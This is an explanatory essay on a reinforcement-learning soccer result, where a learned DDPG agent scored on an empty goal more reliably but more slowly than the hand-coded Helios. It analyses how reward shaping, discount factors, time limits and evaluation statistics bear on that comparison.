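# Learned agents that score more slowly but more reliably than hand-coded ones

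## The robot-soccer comparison and the terms it uses

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Agents trained this way sometimes succeed at a task more often than hand-coded programs but take longer over each attempt. The standard example is from simulated soccer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Parameterized Action Space* (first posted in 2015), Hausknecht and Stone (2016) trained seven agents to score on an empty goal and compared them with Helios, the hand-coded agent that won the 2012 RoboCup 2D championship. Their best agent scored in all 100 of its test episodes and took an average of 108.0 simulator steps per goal. Helios scored in 96.2% of its episodes and took an average of 72.0 steps.

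The learned agent never failed, but it took 50% longer to score. The extra time may have caused the extra goals, but the comparison consists of two averages for each agent. How well those averages support that causal claim depends a good deal on the details of the task.

### Half Field Offense

RoboCup is an international robot soccer competition. In its 2D simulation league, the players, ball and field are flat objects inside a computer. Full matches are long, and their results vary a lot. In *Half Field Offense*, Hausknecht, Mupparaju and colleagues (2016) released a smaller version for research, played on one half of the field and limited to scoring and defending goals. According to UT Austin's *Half Field Offense* page, the general game pits a group of attackers against defenders and a goalkeeper.

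Hausknecht and Stone used the easiest case, with one attacker and no defenders or goalkeeper. The attacker starts at a random position in the attacking half and has to reach the ball, dribble it towards the goal and score. The attempt ends when the ball goes into the goal or out of play, or after 500 steps.

At each step the attacker receives 58 numbers, mostly angles and distances to objects such as the ball, the goal and the corners of the field, along with its own speed and stamina. It then chooses one of four commands. *Dash* and *kick* each take a power and a direction, while *turn* and *tackle* take only a direction. *Tackle* is useless without an opponent. According to the RoboCup Soccer Simulator manual, a player can make only one dash, turn or kick per cycle, so computing decisions faster gives it no extra moves. A step lasts a tenth of a second of simulated time, so in the headline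 comparison the learned agent takes about 10.8 seconds to score a goal and the hand-coded one about 7.2.

Players run faster forwards than sideways or backwards, so an attacker that dashes at the ball without first turning to face it will reach it late, for a reason unrelated to careful aim.

The simulator also adds noise to what players perceive and to what their commands do, so the same kick from the same spot does not always send the ball to the same place. Hausknecht and colleagues say this is why none of the agents they tested scored every time, even with nobody in goal.

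### Helios

Akiyama and Nakashima (2013) describe the 2012 champion as a joint team of Fukuoka University and Osaka Prefecture University. Its players plan during the match by tree search, in which the program lays out possible sequences of actions as a branching tree and looks for a good branch. The team first used this method in 2010, the year it won its first title.

Hausknecht and Stone treat Helios as a high bar, which seems fair on the whole, but the label "champion" is loose. The Helios team says in its team description paper, *TDP HELIOS2013*, that it released only part of its source code. Hausknecht and Stone cite agent2d, which *An Open Source Package for the RoboCup Soccer 2D Simulation* presents as a sample team for others to build on. The program in the comparison was therefore probably closely related to the 2012 champion, but not the complete winning team. Its developers had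 also designed it for eleven-a-side matches, and nobody had tuned it for a lone attacker in front of an empty goal.

Hausknecht and colleagues wrote a much simpler hand-coded agent that uses Helios's ready-made behaviours for moving, dribbling and shooting. It moves when it doesn't have the ball. When it has the ball, it shoots if the goal is nearer than some distance α and the open angle is wider than some angle β, and otherwise it dribbles. An automatic search picked the values of α and β. On the empty goal, this agent scored in 95.6% of episodes, almost exactly Helios's rate, and took 48.9 steps. The learned agent's 108 steps were one and a half times Helios's 72, but more than twice what the simpler agent needed.

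### Policies, rewards and training

A *policy* is the rule that determines an agent's action from what the agent observes. People wrote Helios's policy, while the learned agents use a neural network, a large formula with numerical weights that training adjusts. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from the starting position until success, failure or the time limit.

The *reward* is a number that the agent receives after each step, and the people who set up the training decide what earns it. Half Field Offense reports only how an episode ended, so each researcher has to turn that into a reward. For one of their learning agents, which used an older algorithm called SARSA, Hausknecht and colleagues chose +1 for a goal, −1 for any other ending and 0 for every earlier step.

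A *goal-only reward*, which is given only for scoring, is hard to learn from when the agent has to choose raw commands. An untrained agent picks commands more or less at random, so in this game it jitters around its starting point, never reaches the ball, and never receives a reward. Hausknecht (2016), in *Cooperation and Communication in Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, says that an agent rewarded only for goals never learned to approach the ball or dribble. *Curious Exploration and Return-based Memory Restoration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), however, reports a method that learns the task from goals alone. Hausknecht and Stone used a *shaped reward*, which is also given for progress, in their case for closing in on the ball, getting within kicking range and moving the ball towards the goal.

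The agent does not simply chase the next reward. It learns to maximise a discounted sum of all the rewards to come:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the next step, r₂ the one after that, and so on. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay. A follow-up on the same task, *On-Policy vs. Off-Policy Updates for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2016), set γ to 0.99. At that setting, a reward of 1 counts for about 0.61 after 50 steps and about 0.37 after 100. Discounting can therefore favour early goals even when the reward formula doesn't include time.

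The training method, Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), uses two networks. The *actor* is the policy, which takes in the 58 numbers and outputs a score for each of the four commands, along with the six powers and directions those commands need. The agent carries out the command with the highest score. The *critic* estimates the discounted sum of future rewards after a given action in a given situation. As the agent plays, a memory stores what it observed, what it did, what reward it received and what it observed next. Training draws random samples from this memory, moves the critic's estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the following step, and adjusts the actor's weights to raise the critic's estimate. The agent gets no examples of good shots and learns about soccer only through the reward.

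Each of the seven agents played about 20,000 episodes, which took three days on one graphics card. Around episode 1,500, they began to earn small rewards for approaching the ball. They learned to kick it towards the goal between episodes 2,000 and 8,000, and began to score around episode 10,000.

Those figures measure the speed of *learning*, which is often what papers in this field mean when they call a method fast. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Parametrized Deep Q-Networks Learning*, trained agents on the same soccer task in about an hour on two ordinary processors and compared that with the three days. Faster training is a real advantage, but the soccer comparison is about how slowly a finished policy plays, and a method that trains quickly can still produce a slow player.

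### Goal percentage and time to goal

Hausknecht and colleagues proposed two measures for Half Field Offense. *Goal percentage* is the share of all episodes that end in a goal, usually called success rate in tasks other than soccer. *Time to goal* is the average number of steps to score, counted only over episodes that end in a goal. They made goal percentage the primary measure because scoring is the point of offense. Their only comment on time to goal was that efficient attackers typically seek to minimise it. They did not say how many extra steps would offset a one-point gain in goal percentage.

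The table below shows the results on the empty goal. The last row comes from Hausknecht and Stone's 100 test episodes. The other rows come from 1,000-episode tests by Hausknecht and colleagues, whose figures for Helios match those in the headline comparison.

| Agent | Goal percentage | Time to goal (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among Helios's ready-made behaviours | 41.0 | 186.6 |
| Simple hand-coded rule | 95.6 | 48.9 |
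| SARSA, choosing among the same behaviours | 91.1 | 61.3 |
| Helios | 96.2 | 72.0 |
| Best DDPG agent, choosing raw commands | 100 | 108.0 |

SARSA is also a learned agent, and it scored in fewer steps than Helios did. It chose among behaviours that Helios's programmers had written, which gave it an advantage over the DDPG agents, which had to discover running and kicking for themselves. Its result still shows that a learned agent need not be slower than a hand-coded one.

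Time to goal counts only episodes that end in a goal, so it can be based on very few of them. With two defenders on the field, the random agent scored in one of its 1,000 episodes (0.1%), so its time to goal of 206 steps comes from that episode alone. A policy could also look quick by scoring only from easy starting positions and failing from the rest.

The headline comparison is slightly distorted because Helios's average leaves out the 3.8% of episodes in which it failed, while the best learned agent's average covers all of its episodes. This doesn't change the conclusion that the learned agent was slower. If each of Helios's failures had instead been a goal at step 500, the last possible moment, its average would rise from 72 to about 88 steps, still well below the learned agent's 108.

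### The authors' explanation

Hausknecht and Stone attribute Helios's occasional failures to noise in its actions, which can spoil a kick. They write that the learned agents take extra time to score each goal and become more accurate as a result. They consider the extra time reasonable because the agents are rewarded only for scoring and are under "no real pressure to score more quickly".

All seven learned agents averaged more than 100 steps a goal, so they certainly took extra time. But Hausknecht and Stone ran no test in which the same agent had to hurry, so we can't tell whether the agents were accurate "as a result". They may have been accurate for one reason and slow for another. For example, they might have learned to shoot from very close in, and separately never have learned to run efficiently.

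In the remark about pressure, "rewarded only for scoring" does not quite describe the shaped reward they used. If *time pressure* means anything in the reward, the discount factor or the time limit that makes a later success worth less than an earlier one, it is present whenever γ is below 1. The word "real" in their sentence allows for pressure that was too weak to matter. They may be right that it was, but they did not calculate its size.

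The paper also describes the learned agents' reliability in two different ways. According to the main text, three of the seven scored more reliably than Helios. According to a figure caption, the agents score "nearly as reliably as expert baseline", but take longer. Both statements are defensible, because the text refers to the best three agents and the caption fits the whole group, which averaged 93%, a little below Helios. But they suggest different conclusions about the training. It produced a slower but more reliable player if the best agent is typical, whereas if the group is the better guide, it mostly produced slower players, a few of which were also more reliable.

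Hausknecht and Stone added a goalkeeper in a follow-up, which used a modified training method. The agent now began each episode with the ball, three fifths of the way down the field, and the best version scored in all 100 episodes against a goalkeeper programmed by the Helios team. They reported that Helios's own attacker scored 81.4% of the time. This gap is far wider than the one on the empty goal, which makes it easier to believe that the learned agent is really more reliable. However, they didn't report this agent's time to goal, so we can't tell from this result whether it was again slower.

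Judging the original result therefore requires knowing how strongly the reward and the discount favoured an early goal. It also requires knowing whether the difference between 100 out of 100 and 96.2% reflects skill, or could come from luck and picking the best of seven agents. Another question is whether the agent would miss more often if it hurried. If it would, the remaining questions are how many steps a goal is worth, whether training could have produced an agent that was both fast and reliable, and whether the slowness points to something the reward's designers wanted but left out.

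## How much time pressure a reward contains

The reward formula, the discount factor and the time limit determine how much a goal at step 108 is worth compared with a goal at step 72. Anyone who knows all three can calculate how many extra steps a given gain in goal percentage is worth under a training setup, without watching the agent play. This calculation is easiest for a goal-only reward, which the 2015 agents didn't have.

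### Goals only, with no discount

The *value* of a policy is the discounted sum of rewards it collects in an average episode. With a goal-only reward and γ = 1, a goal counts for 1 whenever it comes, so

V = p

where p is the probability of scoring. Time doesn't appear in the formula. An agent that scores in 96% of episodes and takes 50 steps has exactly the same value as one that scores in 96% and takes 400.

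If extra time raises p, even by a tenth of a percentage point, the slower policy is better and ideal training would find it. If extra time doesn't change p, the slower policy is no worse, and the agent's pace will depend on accidents of training, such as which way of running it discovered first. A slow agent trained with this reward could therefore be using the extra time to score more reliably, or using it to no benefit.

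A reward formula that ignores time doesn't have to produce a slow agent either. The SARSA agent scored faster than Helios, although its reward was +1 for a goal and −1 for any other ending. With no discount, a policy that scores with probability p has the value p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 under this reward, so policies are ranked only by their probability of scoring.

### Adding a discount

With γ below 1, a goal after T steps counts for γ^T, and the value becomes

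V = E[γ^T, counting only episodes that end in a goal]

where E stands for the average over episodes and a failed episode contributes 0. (Under the convention in which the very first reward escapes the discount, the exponent is T − 1. That multiplies every policy's value by the same amount and changes no comparison.)

Suppose a referee may stop the attempt at any step, with probability 1 − γ each time. V in this formula can then be read as the probability of scoring before the referee stops the attempt. At γ = 0.99, the chance of being stopped is 1% at each step, so an agent that needs 100 steps to score will be stopped more often than not.

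The published results give only average times, so the value has to be approximated as p multiplied by γ raised to the mean time to goal. At γ = 0.99, this is 0.962 × 0.99^72, or about 0.47, for Helios and 1 × 0.99^108, or about 0.34, for the best learned agent. The learned agent's value is considerably lower even though it never missed and Helios sometimes did.

The 36 extra steps multiply the value of a goal by 0.99^36, which is about 0.70, so they cost 30% of it. Going from 96.2% to 100% adds only 4%. For the slow agent to come out ahead, the discount over 36 steps must take away less than the extra reliability adds:

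γ^36 > 0.962, so γ > 0.962^(1/36) ≈ 0.9989

The same calculation for all four of the competent agents on the empty goal, taking their measured goal percentages at face value, gives this:

| Agent | Value at γ = 1 | At γ = 0.999 | At γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best DDPG agent (100%, 108.0 steps) | 1.00 | 0.898 | 0.34 |
| Helios (96.2%, 72.0 steps) | 0.96 | 0.895 | 0.47 |
| Simple hand-coded rule (95.6%, 48.9 steps) | 0.96 | 0.910 | 0.58 |
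| SARSA (91.1%, 61.3 steps) | 0.91 | 0.857 | 0.49 |

The DDPG agent is the best of the four at γ = 1 and the worst at 0.99. By 0.99, SARSA has also overtaken Helios, even though it misses more than twice as often. At 0.999, the DDPG agent and Helios are almost level, and the simple rule beats both. The DDPG agent matches the simple rule only when γ reaches about 0.9992.

The values in the table are somewhat too low, especially for agents whose times vary a lot, because they are calculated from mean times. A few very quick goals raise the average of γ^T more than goals that are slow by the same margin lower it. Only a very large spread would change the ranking at 0.99, though. Even if Helios took exactly 72 steps every time, the learned agent would match it only if, say, half its goals came at about step 24 and the other half at about step 192.

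A discount favours speed only when the agent expects a positive return. If failure earns a reward of −1, as it did for SARSA, then γ < 1 also makes the penalty smaller the later it comes. At γ = 0.99, the discounted penalty is about 0.61 for missing at step 50 but less than 0.01 for letting time run out at step 500. An agent that expects to fail therefore does better by stalling. This hardly matters with an empty goal, since every competent agent expects to score, but against a good goalkeeper the same discount could teach an attacker not to shoot.

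### How long to line up a shot

The comparison above takes two finished agents as given. To see what a discount does to an agent that can choose its own pace, suppose an attacker already has the ball. It can shoot at once and score 80% of the time, or spend t extra steps getting closer, in which case its chance of scoring is

p(t) = 1 − 0.2e^(−t/15)

These numbers are invented, but the diminishing returns they show are reasonable. The chance of a miss falls from 20% to about 7% after 15 extra steps and to under 3% after 30.

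The agent should keep approaching as long as one more step raises p by a larger proportion than the discount takes away. At γ = 0.99 the step has to improve p by about 1% of its current value. In symbols, the best t satisfies p′(t)/p(t) = −ln γ, where p′(t) is the rate at which the chance of scoring is still rising. Solving for t gives:

| γ | Best number of extra steps | Chance of scoring |
|---|---|---|
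| 0.98 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.99 | about 6 | 87% |
| 0.999 | about 39 | 98.5% |
| 1 | as many as the clock allows | close to 100% |

In this example, raising the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the approach time by more than six and cuts misses from 13% to 1.5%. Below about γ = 0.983, the attacker shouldn't approach at all. The time it took to reach the ball doesn't affect these results, because it discounts every option by the same factor.

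At γ = 1 the formula has no best t, because waiting longer always helps a little. But the benefit soon becomes too small to detect in training. After 60 extra steps the chance of scoring is 99.6%, and going to 120 extra steps adds less than half a percentage point. An agent would need thousands of episodes to learn that the longer approach was better. So an agent trained without a discount will probably settle at a moderate pace, and the exact pace will be weak evidence of what the reward favours.

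### What a time limit adds

If an agent is rewarded only for scoring, with no discount and a time limit of L steps, the value of its policy is the probability of scoring by step L. A goal is worth the same at any step up to the limit and nothing after it. The limit therefore pushes the agent to score faster only to the extent that its attempts risk running out of time.

Suppose that everything except the extra approach in the example above takes 50 to 150 steps, with every length equally likely. If the limit is 500 steps, the attacker can spend 350 extra steps without ever running out of time. If the limit is 150, each extra step makes another 1% of its attempts run out of time, and the best extra approach is again about 6 steps. A tight limit can therefore create as much time pressure as a discount of 0.99.

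The 500-step limit in Hausknecht and Stone's experiment looks loose. Their agents took between 105 and 119 steps to score on average, so an agent could have taken four times as long on a typical attempt and still scored in time. The limit probably mattered early in training, when agents wandered, but very little afterwards.

Half Field Offense also has a much tighter time limit, however. According to Hausknecht and colleagues, an episode ends if no agent has approached the ball for 100 steps. OpenAI's version of the task, *gym_soccer*, has the same limit for a ball that nobody touches, and *gym-soccer*, a modified copy of that version, lists a 100-step limit among its changes to match Hausknecht and Stone's setup. An attacker that starts far from the ball therefore has to reach it quickly. After that, it can restart the count with each touch, so the rule puts almost no pressure on it to dribble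 quickly.

To respond sensibly to a deadline, an agent also needs to know how much time is left. The inputs that Hausknecht and Stone single out as most relevant do not include a clock. Without one, an agent can't take its time early on and then hurry near the end. It can only learn a general pace that usually avoids running out of time.

Designers can also penalize time directly, as Cohen did in *update soccer-2v1 reward function from test branch*, a code change to a Unity soccer game in which strikers receive a penalty of 1/3000 at every step. Hausknecht and Stone's reward has no such penalty, but it includes much besides goals.

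### The reward used in 2015

Hausknecht and Stone regarded winning full matches as the true reward in this domain, and they called the need for a shaped one "disappointing". At each step t, their agents received

rₜ = [dₜ₋₁(a,b) − dₜ(a,b)] + Kₜ + 3[dₜ₋₁(b,g) − dₜ(b,g)] + 5Gₜ

Here d(a,b) is the distance from the agent to the ball, and d(b,g) is the distance from the ball to the centre of the goal. Kₜ is 1 the first time in an episode that the agent gets close enough to kick, and 0 otherwise. Gₜ is 1 when the agent scores.

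When a player kicks the ball a distance x straight towards the goal, the ball gets x closer to the goal but also x further from the player. With equal weights these two changes would cancel, and the agent would get no reward for the kick until it caught up with the ball. The factor of 3 on the ball's progress towards the goal gives the kick a net reward of 2x straight away.

**Without a discount, the distance terms don't depend on time.** Each step's payment is the old distance minus the new one. Added up over an episode, all the intermediate distances cancel, leaving only the start and the end:

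[d₀(a,b) − d₁(a,b)] + [d₁(a,b) − d₂(a,b)] + … = d₀(a,b) − d_T(a,b)

An agent that runs straight to the ball collects the same total as one that zigzags there. It can't earn extra by running back and forth, either, because it loses on the way out what it gained on the way in. In an episode that ends with a goal, the ball finishes at roughly zero distance from the goal, so the whole undiscounted reward comes to about

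6 + d₀(a,b) + 3d₀(b,g) − d_T(a,b)

The starting distances are random, so once the agent is sure to score, it can only influence d_T(a,b), its distance from the ball when the ball goes in. A smaller distance earns more reward, so the formula slightly favors walking the ball into the net over shooting from a distance, which Hausknecht and Stone don't mention.

How slight the effect is depends on the units of distance. In their follow-up, Hausknecht and Stone give 11 as the maximum possible reward on this task. Subtracting 5 for the goal and 1 for reaching the ball leaves about 5 for all the progress an agent can make, so the distances can't be in metres. The ball's longest journey to the goal is at most 5/3 of a unit. Scoring from 0.2 units away instead of from close in lowers the reward by 0.2, which at 5 per goal equals a loss of 4 percentage points in goal probability. That is about the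 whole gap between Helios and the best learned agent. With no discount, then, the reward formula would itself push an agent towards slower and probably more accurate play.

**With a discount, the distance terms reward speed**, because early progress counts for more than late progress. If an agent closes a gap of 20 units at a steady rate with γ = 0.99, closing it in 20 steps is worth 18.2 and closing it in 40 steps is worth 16.6, or 9% less. The 20 units are illustrative and not on the soccer scale, but the 9% is the same in any units. The slower agent also reaches everything that follows, including the goal, 20 steps later.

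Hausknecht and Stone calculate each progress reward as the old distance minus the new one, which adds time pressure whenever γ is below 1. Subtracting γ times the new distance instead would remove this pressure, because the intermediate distances would cancel in the discounted sum, leaving only the endpoints.

This rough calculation assumes that the agent starts half a unit from the ball, the ball starts one unit from the goal, the agent spends a third of its time reaching the ball, and everything moves at a steady rate. At γ = 0.99, the discounted return of a successful episode is about 5.5 if it takes 72 steps and about 4.3 if it takes 108, a difference of 1.2. Raising the goal percentage from 96.2% to 100% at the faster pace would add about 0.09 to the average return, if a miss loses only the reward for the goal. The loss from the delay is therefore about 13 times the gain from the extra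 reliability, compared with 8 times under a goal-only reward at the same discount. The progress rewards make speed matter more relative to reliability, because an agent collects most of them whether or not it scores.

Less than half of the maximum reward comes from the goal, so Hausknecht and Stone's phrase "rewarded only for scoring" doesn't describe their formula. They may have meant that the formula has no term for time, which is true, but time could still have an effect.

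These sums change in other versions of the task. The code in *gym_soccer* weights the ball's progress towards goal at 0.6 instead of 3. A standing player who kicks towards goal then loses 0.4 for each unit the ball travels, until the player catches up with it, which makes long shots less attractive. According to the notes to *gym-soccer*, the term for the ball's distance from goal in Hausknecht and Stone's own code became active only once the agent had the ball. That should change little on the empty goal, since the ball doesn't move until someone touches it.

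The scale of the distances has also changed. According to *RoboCup 2D Half Field Offense*, the simulator's code page, earlier versions divided distances by a maximum that was too small, so the resulting distances were too large. A reward computed from them would give progress more weight relative to the fixed 5 for a goal. Two papers that both report "scoring on an empty goal" may therefore describe agents under noticeably different pressure to hurry.

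### Which discount the agents had

All of this depends on γ, which the 2015 paper uses in its equations without giving a value. The best evidence is Hausknecht and Stone's follow-up of July 2016, which kept the same reward formula and set γ to 0.99, a common default in the field. But they had changed other settings by then. For example, the actor's learning rate was a hundred times smaller, and the memory of past experience held 500,000 steps, while the earlier paper describes a typical size of one million. They could have changed γ too, so 0.99 is a likely value for the original agents but isn't documented.

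The remark about "no real pressure" would hold only if γ had been much closer to 1. At 0.999, a delay of 36 steps reduces the value of a goal by 3.5%, which is roughly what the extra reliability is worth, so the pressure could fairly be called weak. At 0.99, the pressure is strong enough that, under a goal-only reward, an agent scoring every time in 108 steps would gain by speeding up to 72 steps even if its goal percentage dropped to 70%.

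If γ was 0.99, the slow agent was not maximizing its training objective, unless playing faster would have lowered its accuracy by some 30 percentage points. Such a large drop seems unlikely in front of an empty goal, since Helios manages 96.2% at the faster pace. It seems more likely that the agents had not learned to play faster, even though faster play would have earned them more.

### Two accounts of the same reward

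Hausknecht and Stone saw no real time pressure in the 2015 reward formula, but Xiong and colleagues, who copied it for their own soccer agents, thought it contained enough to explain why their agents sped up. In the caption to their learning curves, they write that after the first 250,000 training iterations the agent learns to score "as quick as possible as the discount factor γ exists".

Xiong and colleagues are right that discounting rewards speed. Any γ below 1 makes an earlier goal worth more, and with this formula it also makes earlier progress worth more. But "as quick as possible" overstates the effect, because an agent should still spend a few more steps on a safer shot when the better chance of scoring outweighs the discount, as the attacker in the example does at γ = 0.99. Xiong and colleagues also don't state the γ they used for soccer, so the strength of the time pressure on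 their agents is as uncertain as it is for the 2015 agents.

Their learning curves are weaker evidence than the caption suggests. Episodes got longer at first, which Xiong and colleagues attribute to the 100-step rule, because an episode is cut short if the agent never kicks the ball and continues once the agent learns to reach it. Later the episodes got shorter. A discount would produce that, but so would ordinary improvement, since an agent that learns to run straight and kick cleanly will score sooner even if scoring sooner earns no extra reward. Separating the two would require training the same agents with γ at or very near 1, and Xiong and colleagues report no such run.

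Their finished agents scored in fewer steps than the 2015 agents, with the same reward formula but a different learning algorithm. So the formula alone can't explain why the 2015 agents were slower. Either the discounts differed, or one algorithm was better at responding to the reward's time pressure.

The second possibility is plausible, because in DDPG a wasted step affects the actor's training only if it lowers the critic's estimate. In the rough calculation above, an agent that has just reached the ball has an expected further reward of about 5.5. At γ = 0.99, one wasted step lowers that by about 0.05, while a missed goal lowers it by up to 5. A critic that is wrong by a few per cent can still train an agent not to miss, but it will often fail to distinguish a fast dribble from a slow one.

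## Whether the gap in reliability is real

The best learned agent scored in 100% of its episodes and Helios in 96.2%. Luck can produce a gap that small, and so can a test that suits one player better than the other. If either did, the learned agent may not be more accurate than Helios, and there may be no advantage to explain by the extra time it takes to score.

### What 100 episodes can show

A measured goal percentage is an estimate of an agent's true rate, meaning the share of episodes it would score in if the test went on forever. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range of true rates that fit the measurement, and the method for calculating it captures the true rate in about 95 tests out of 100. For an agent with 100 goals in 100 episodes, the interval runs up to 100%. Its lower end is the rate at which a perfect score would have only a 2.5% chance:

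p^100 = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/100) ≈ 0.964

The learned agent's true rate could therefore be as low as 96.4%. Helios's figure of 96.2% comes from 1,000 episodes, so its standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is √(0.962 × 0.038 / 1000), or about 0.6 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a range of 95.0% to 97.4%, which overlaps with the learned agent's range.

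Two agents can differ even when their intervals overlap. An agent with Helios's rate would score 100 times out of 100 only about 2% of the time (0.962^100). That chance rises to 7% if Helios's true rate is at the top of its interval and falls to 0.6% if it is at the bottom. For one agent tested once, this is fairly good evidence of a real difference, but the difference could be tiny, because a perfect score is consistent with a true rate of 97% as well as one of 99.9%.

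A longer test would have taken little extra work, since each learned agent had already played about 20,000 episodes in training. Scoring in all of 1,000 further episodes would have raised the lower end of the interval to 99.6%. MacAlpine, Torabi and colleagues (2018), in *UT Austin Villa*, ran a longer test after their team won the 2018 title in RoboCup's 3D simulation league, where the players are simulated humanoid robots. The team had won 23 games and outscored its opponents 143 to 0, but they thought 23 games too few to establish that it was better than the other teams, so they played 1,000 games against each of the other six.

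According to *RoboLab* (2026), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, ten trials leave an uncertainty of about 19 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 90%. It recommends at least 100 episodes per task to distinguish policies that differ by less than 10 points. The soccer gap is under 4 points, so detecting it takes more episodes. A researcher would need about 460 per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 96.2% and 99%.

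Many papers don't give readers enough information to do this calculation. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 papers on robot hands and found that only 70 stated how many trials a reported success rate was based on.

### The best of seven agents

The 2% figure applies to an agent that the researchers picked before the test. Hausknecht and Stone tested seven agents, and the headline comparison uses the one that came out best. If all seven had exactly Helios's rate, the chance that at least one would get a perfect score is

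1 − (1 − 0.962^100)^7 ≈ 0.14

or about 14%.

However, some of the seven agents must have been worse than Helios. They averaged 93%, or about 650 goals in 700 episodes, whereas seven agents with Helios's rate would score about 673, give or take 10. Fewer agents therefore had a realistic chance of a lucky perfect score. If only the best three matched Helios, the chance of at least one perfect score falls to about 6%.

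Three of the seven agents scored more reliably than Helios in testing, but this is weak evidence of a real difference. In a test of 100 episodes, an agent beats Helios's 96.2% if it misses three times or fewer. An agent exactly as reliable as Helios would do that 47% of the time, so we'd expect about three out of seven such agents to look better by chance.

Picking the highest of several noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winner is. Suppose seven identical agents each have a true rate of 93%. After 100 episodes each, the best of them will typically show about 96%, which is Helios's level, even though all seven are equally good. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which describes an automated search for better learning algorithms, reports this effect in its own results. The programs that won the search scored lower on seven of nine tasks when the researchers re-tested them.

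Re-testing the winner on new episodes solves this problem for that agent, but it doesn't show whether the same training would produce another agent as good. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) draws this distinction for language models, and it applies equally to soccer. Each training run starts from a different *seed*, a number that fixes its random choices. More tests of a finished policy measure that policy more precisely, but only runs with new seeds repeat the training. Three of the seven runs beat Helios, so the share of all such runs that would beat it could be anywhere from 10% to 82%, even if every agent's own rate were known exactly.

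Results can vary widely between training runs of the same method. In *R2D-RL*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who include the developer of agent2d, built a new training environment on the same soccer simulator. They used a method called QMIX to train one attacker to score past one opponent. In the most successful version, three runs that differed only in their seeds scored in 96%, 86% and 0% of test episodes. The average is 61%, so quoting only the best run would overstate how well the method works.

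DDPG, the algorithm behind the 2015 agents, has a similar reputation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an experiment by Henderson and colleagues (2018) on several algorithms, including DDPG, in which changing only the seed could make one algorithm's results look like another's. It also cites Agarwal and colleagues (2021), who found that when average scores from five runs per game were compared on a set of Atari games, a useless change to the algorithm looked like an improvement more than half the time.

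The number of runs needed depends on the task. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the average confidence interval narrowed from about 90% with two runs to 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to give similar results and therefore a narrow interval, but the next 17 runs contradicted it.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) recommends publishing the learning curves and reporting the median of at least five training runs, so that one unusual run doesn't determine the main result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, asks for confidence intervals and for final test scenarios that weren't used in tuning. When a claim is about the best of several candidates, this means choosing the best on one set of episodes and measuring it on another. Where trials are expensive, as on physical robots, *Beyond Binary Success*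 (2026) offers a sequential test, which checks results as they come in and can stop early without losing statistical rigour. The test also works for measures other than success or failure.

Hausknecht and Stone did better than many by training seven agents and describing all of them. But their headline figure of 100% is the best agent's result, and is easily compared with averages by mistake. The 91.1% that Hausknecht and colleagues report for SARSA is an average over ten training runs. The comparable average for the DDPG agents is 93%.

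On this evidence, the best learned agent is probably somewhat more reliable than Helios on an empty goal. These seven runs don't show that the training method as a whole produces more reliable agents. Later replications, which had more runs and longer tests, are better evidence on that question.

### What Helios was built to do

Helios's programmers wrote it for eleven-a-side matches, in which opponents chase the ball and a slow player loses it. MacAlpine and colleagues say they worked on faster kicks because the longer a kick attempt takes, the more likely opponents are to stop it. In 2017 they introduced a "fast walk kick", which lets a robot kick as soon as it reaches the ball, without first stopping to balance.

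With no goalkeeper or defenders to block a shot, an attacker can dribble almost to the goal line before shooting and lose nothing as long as it beats the time limit. If Helios gives up some accuracy to play quickly, the empty-goal test measures the lost accuracy but not the benefit of speed against opponents. A fair summary would be that an agent trained for this exact task did slightly better than a program written for a harder one.

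For 2018, MacAlpine and colleagues added fast walk kicks for a wider range of distances. They measured the effect by playing 1,000 games against each rival team with the addition switched off. The results were mixed: without it, their team did slightly worse against the strongest rivals and slightly better against two weaker ones. Because the addition was a wider choice of distances, we can't learn much about speed itself from this test. The benchmark by Hausknecht and colleagues gives some indirect evidence about speed, since it includes tests with opponents:

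| Agent | Against a goalkeeper | Against two opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Simple hand-coded rule | 64.7% in 68.7 steps | 39.7% in 71.6 steps |
| Helios | 73.8% in 79.1 steps | 34.1% in 103.9 steps |
| SARSA | 88.9% in 85.3 steps | 40.4% in 93.5 steps |

The slowest agent scored most often against a goalkeeper alone but least often against two opponents. That would make sense if a lone goalkeeper mostly guards the goal while a second opponent is free to go after the ball. However, the three agents differ in many ways besides speed, so the table is consistent with the argument about slow kicks but doesn't establish it.

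The goalkeeper column is also better evidence that a learned agent can outscore Helios than the 2015 headline result is. SARSA leads by 15 percentage points, averaged over ten training runs. Because it used Helios's behaviours, it mainly learned when to shoot.

Hausknecht and Stone's later agent scored 100 times out of 100 against a goalkeeper, an even larger lead over the 81.4% they gave for Helios. Luck can't explain a gap that large, but the Helios figure may belong to a different task. In the benchmark, two Helios attackers score against a goalkeeper 81.4% of the time, and a lone one scores 73.8% of the time. The learned agent also began each episode with the ball. The true gap could be wider or narrower than reported, depending on where Helios started.

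### Other differences between the tests

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* advises researchers to give agents the same actions, observations, episode length and reward when comparing them. Helios has no reward to match, because people wrote its policy, but the other three conditions still apply.

The learned agents and Helios had nearly equal observations. The learned agents were taught to act from scratch, but the 58 numbers they received came from Helios's *world model*, the hand-written code that turns a player's noisy perceptions into estimates of where everything is. Both players also ultimately acted through the same basic commands. The noise that Hausknecht and Stone blame for Helios's missed kicks is part of the simulator, so the learned agents had to cope with it too.

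The starting positions are less certain. A test of 100 episodes can only give a whole-number percentage, so Helios's 96.2% must come from a different test, almost certainly the 1,000-episode benchmark. Both agents probably started from random positions, but not the same ones. Running both from the same starting positions would remove this uncertainty and make a small difference in reliability easier to detect.

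The two papers also describe different time limits, but Helios scores so quickly that the choice of limit can hardly have prevented many goals.

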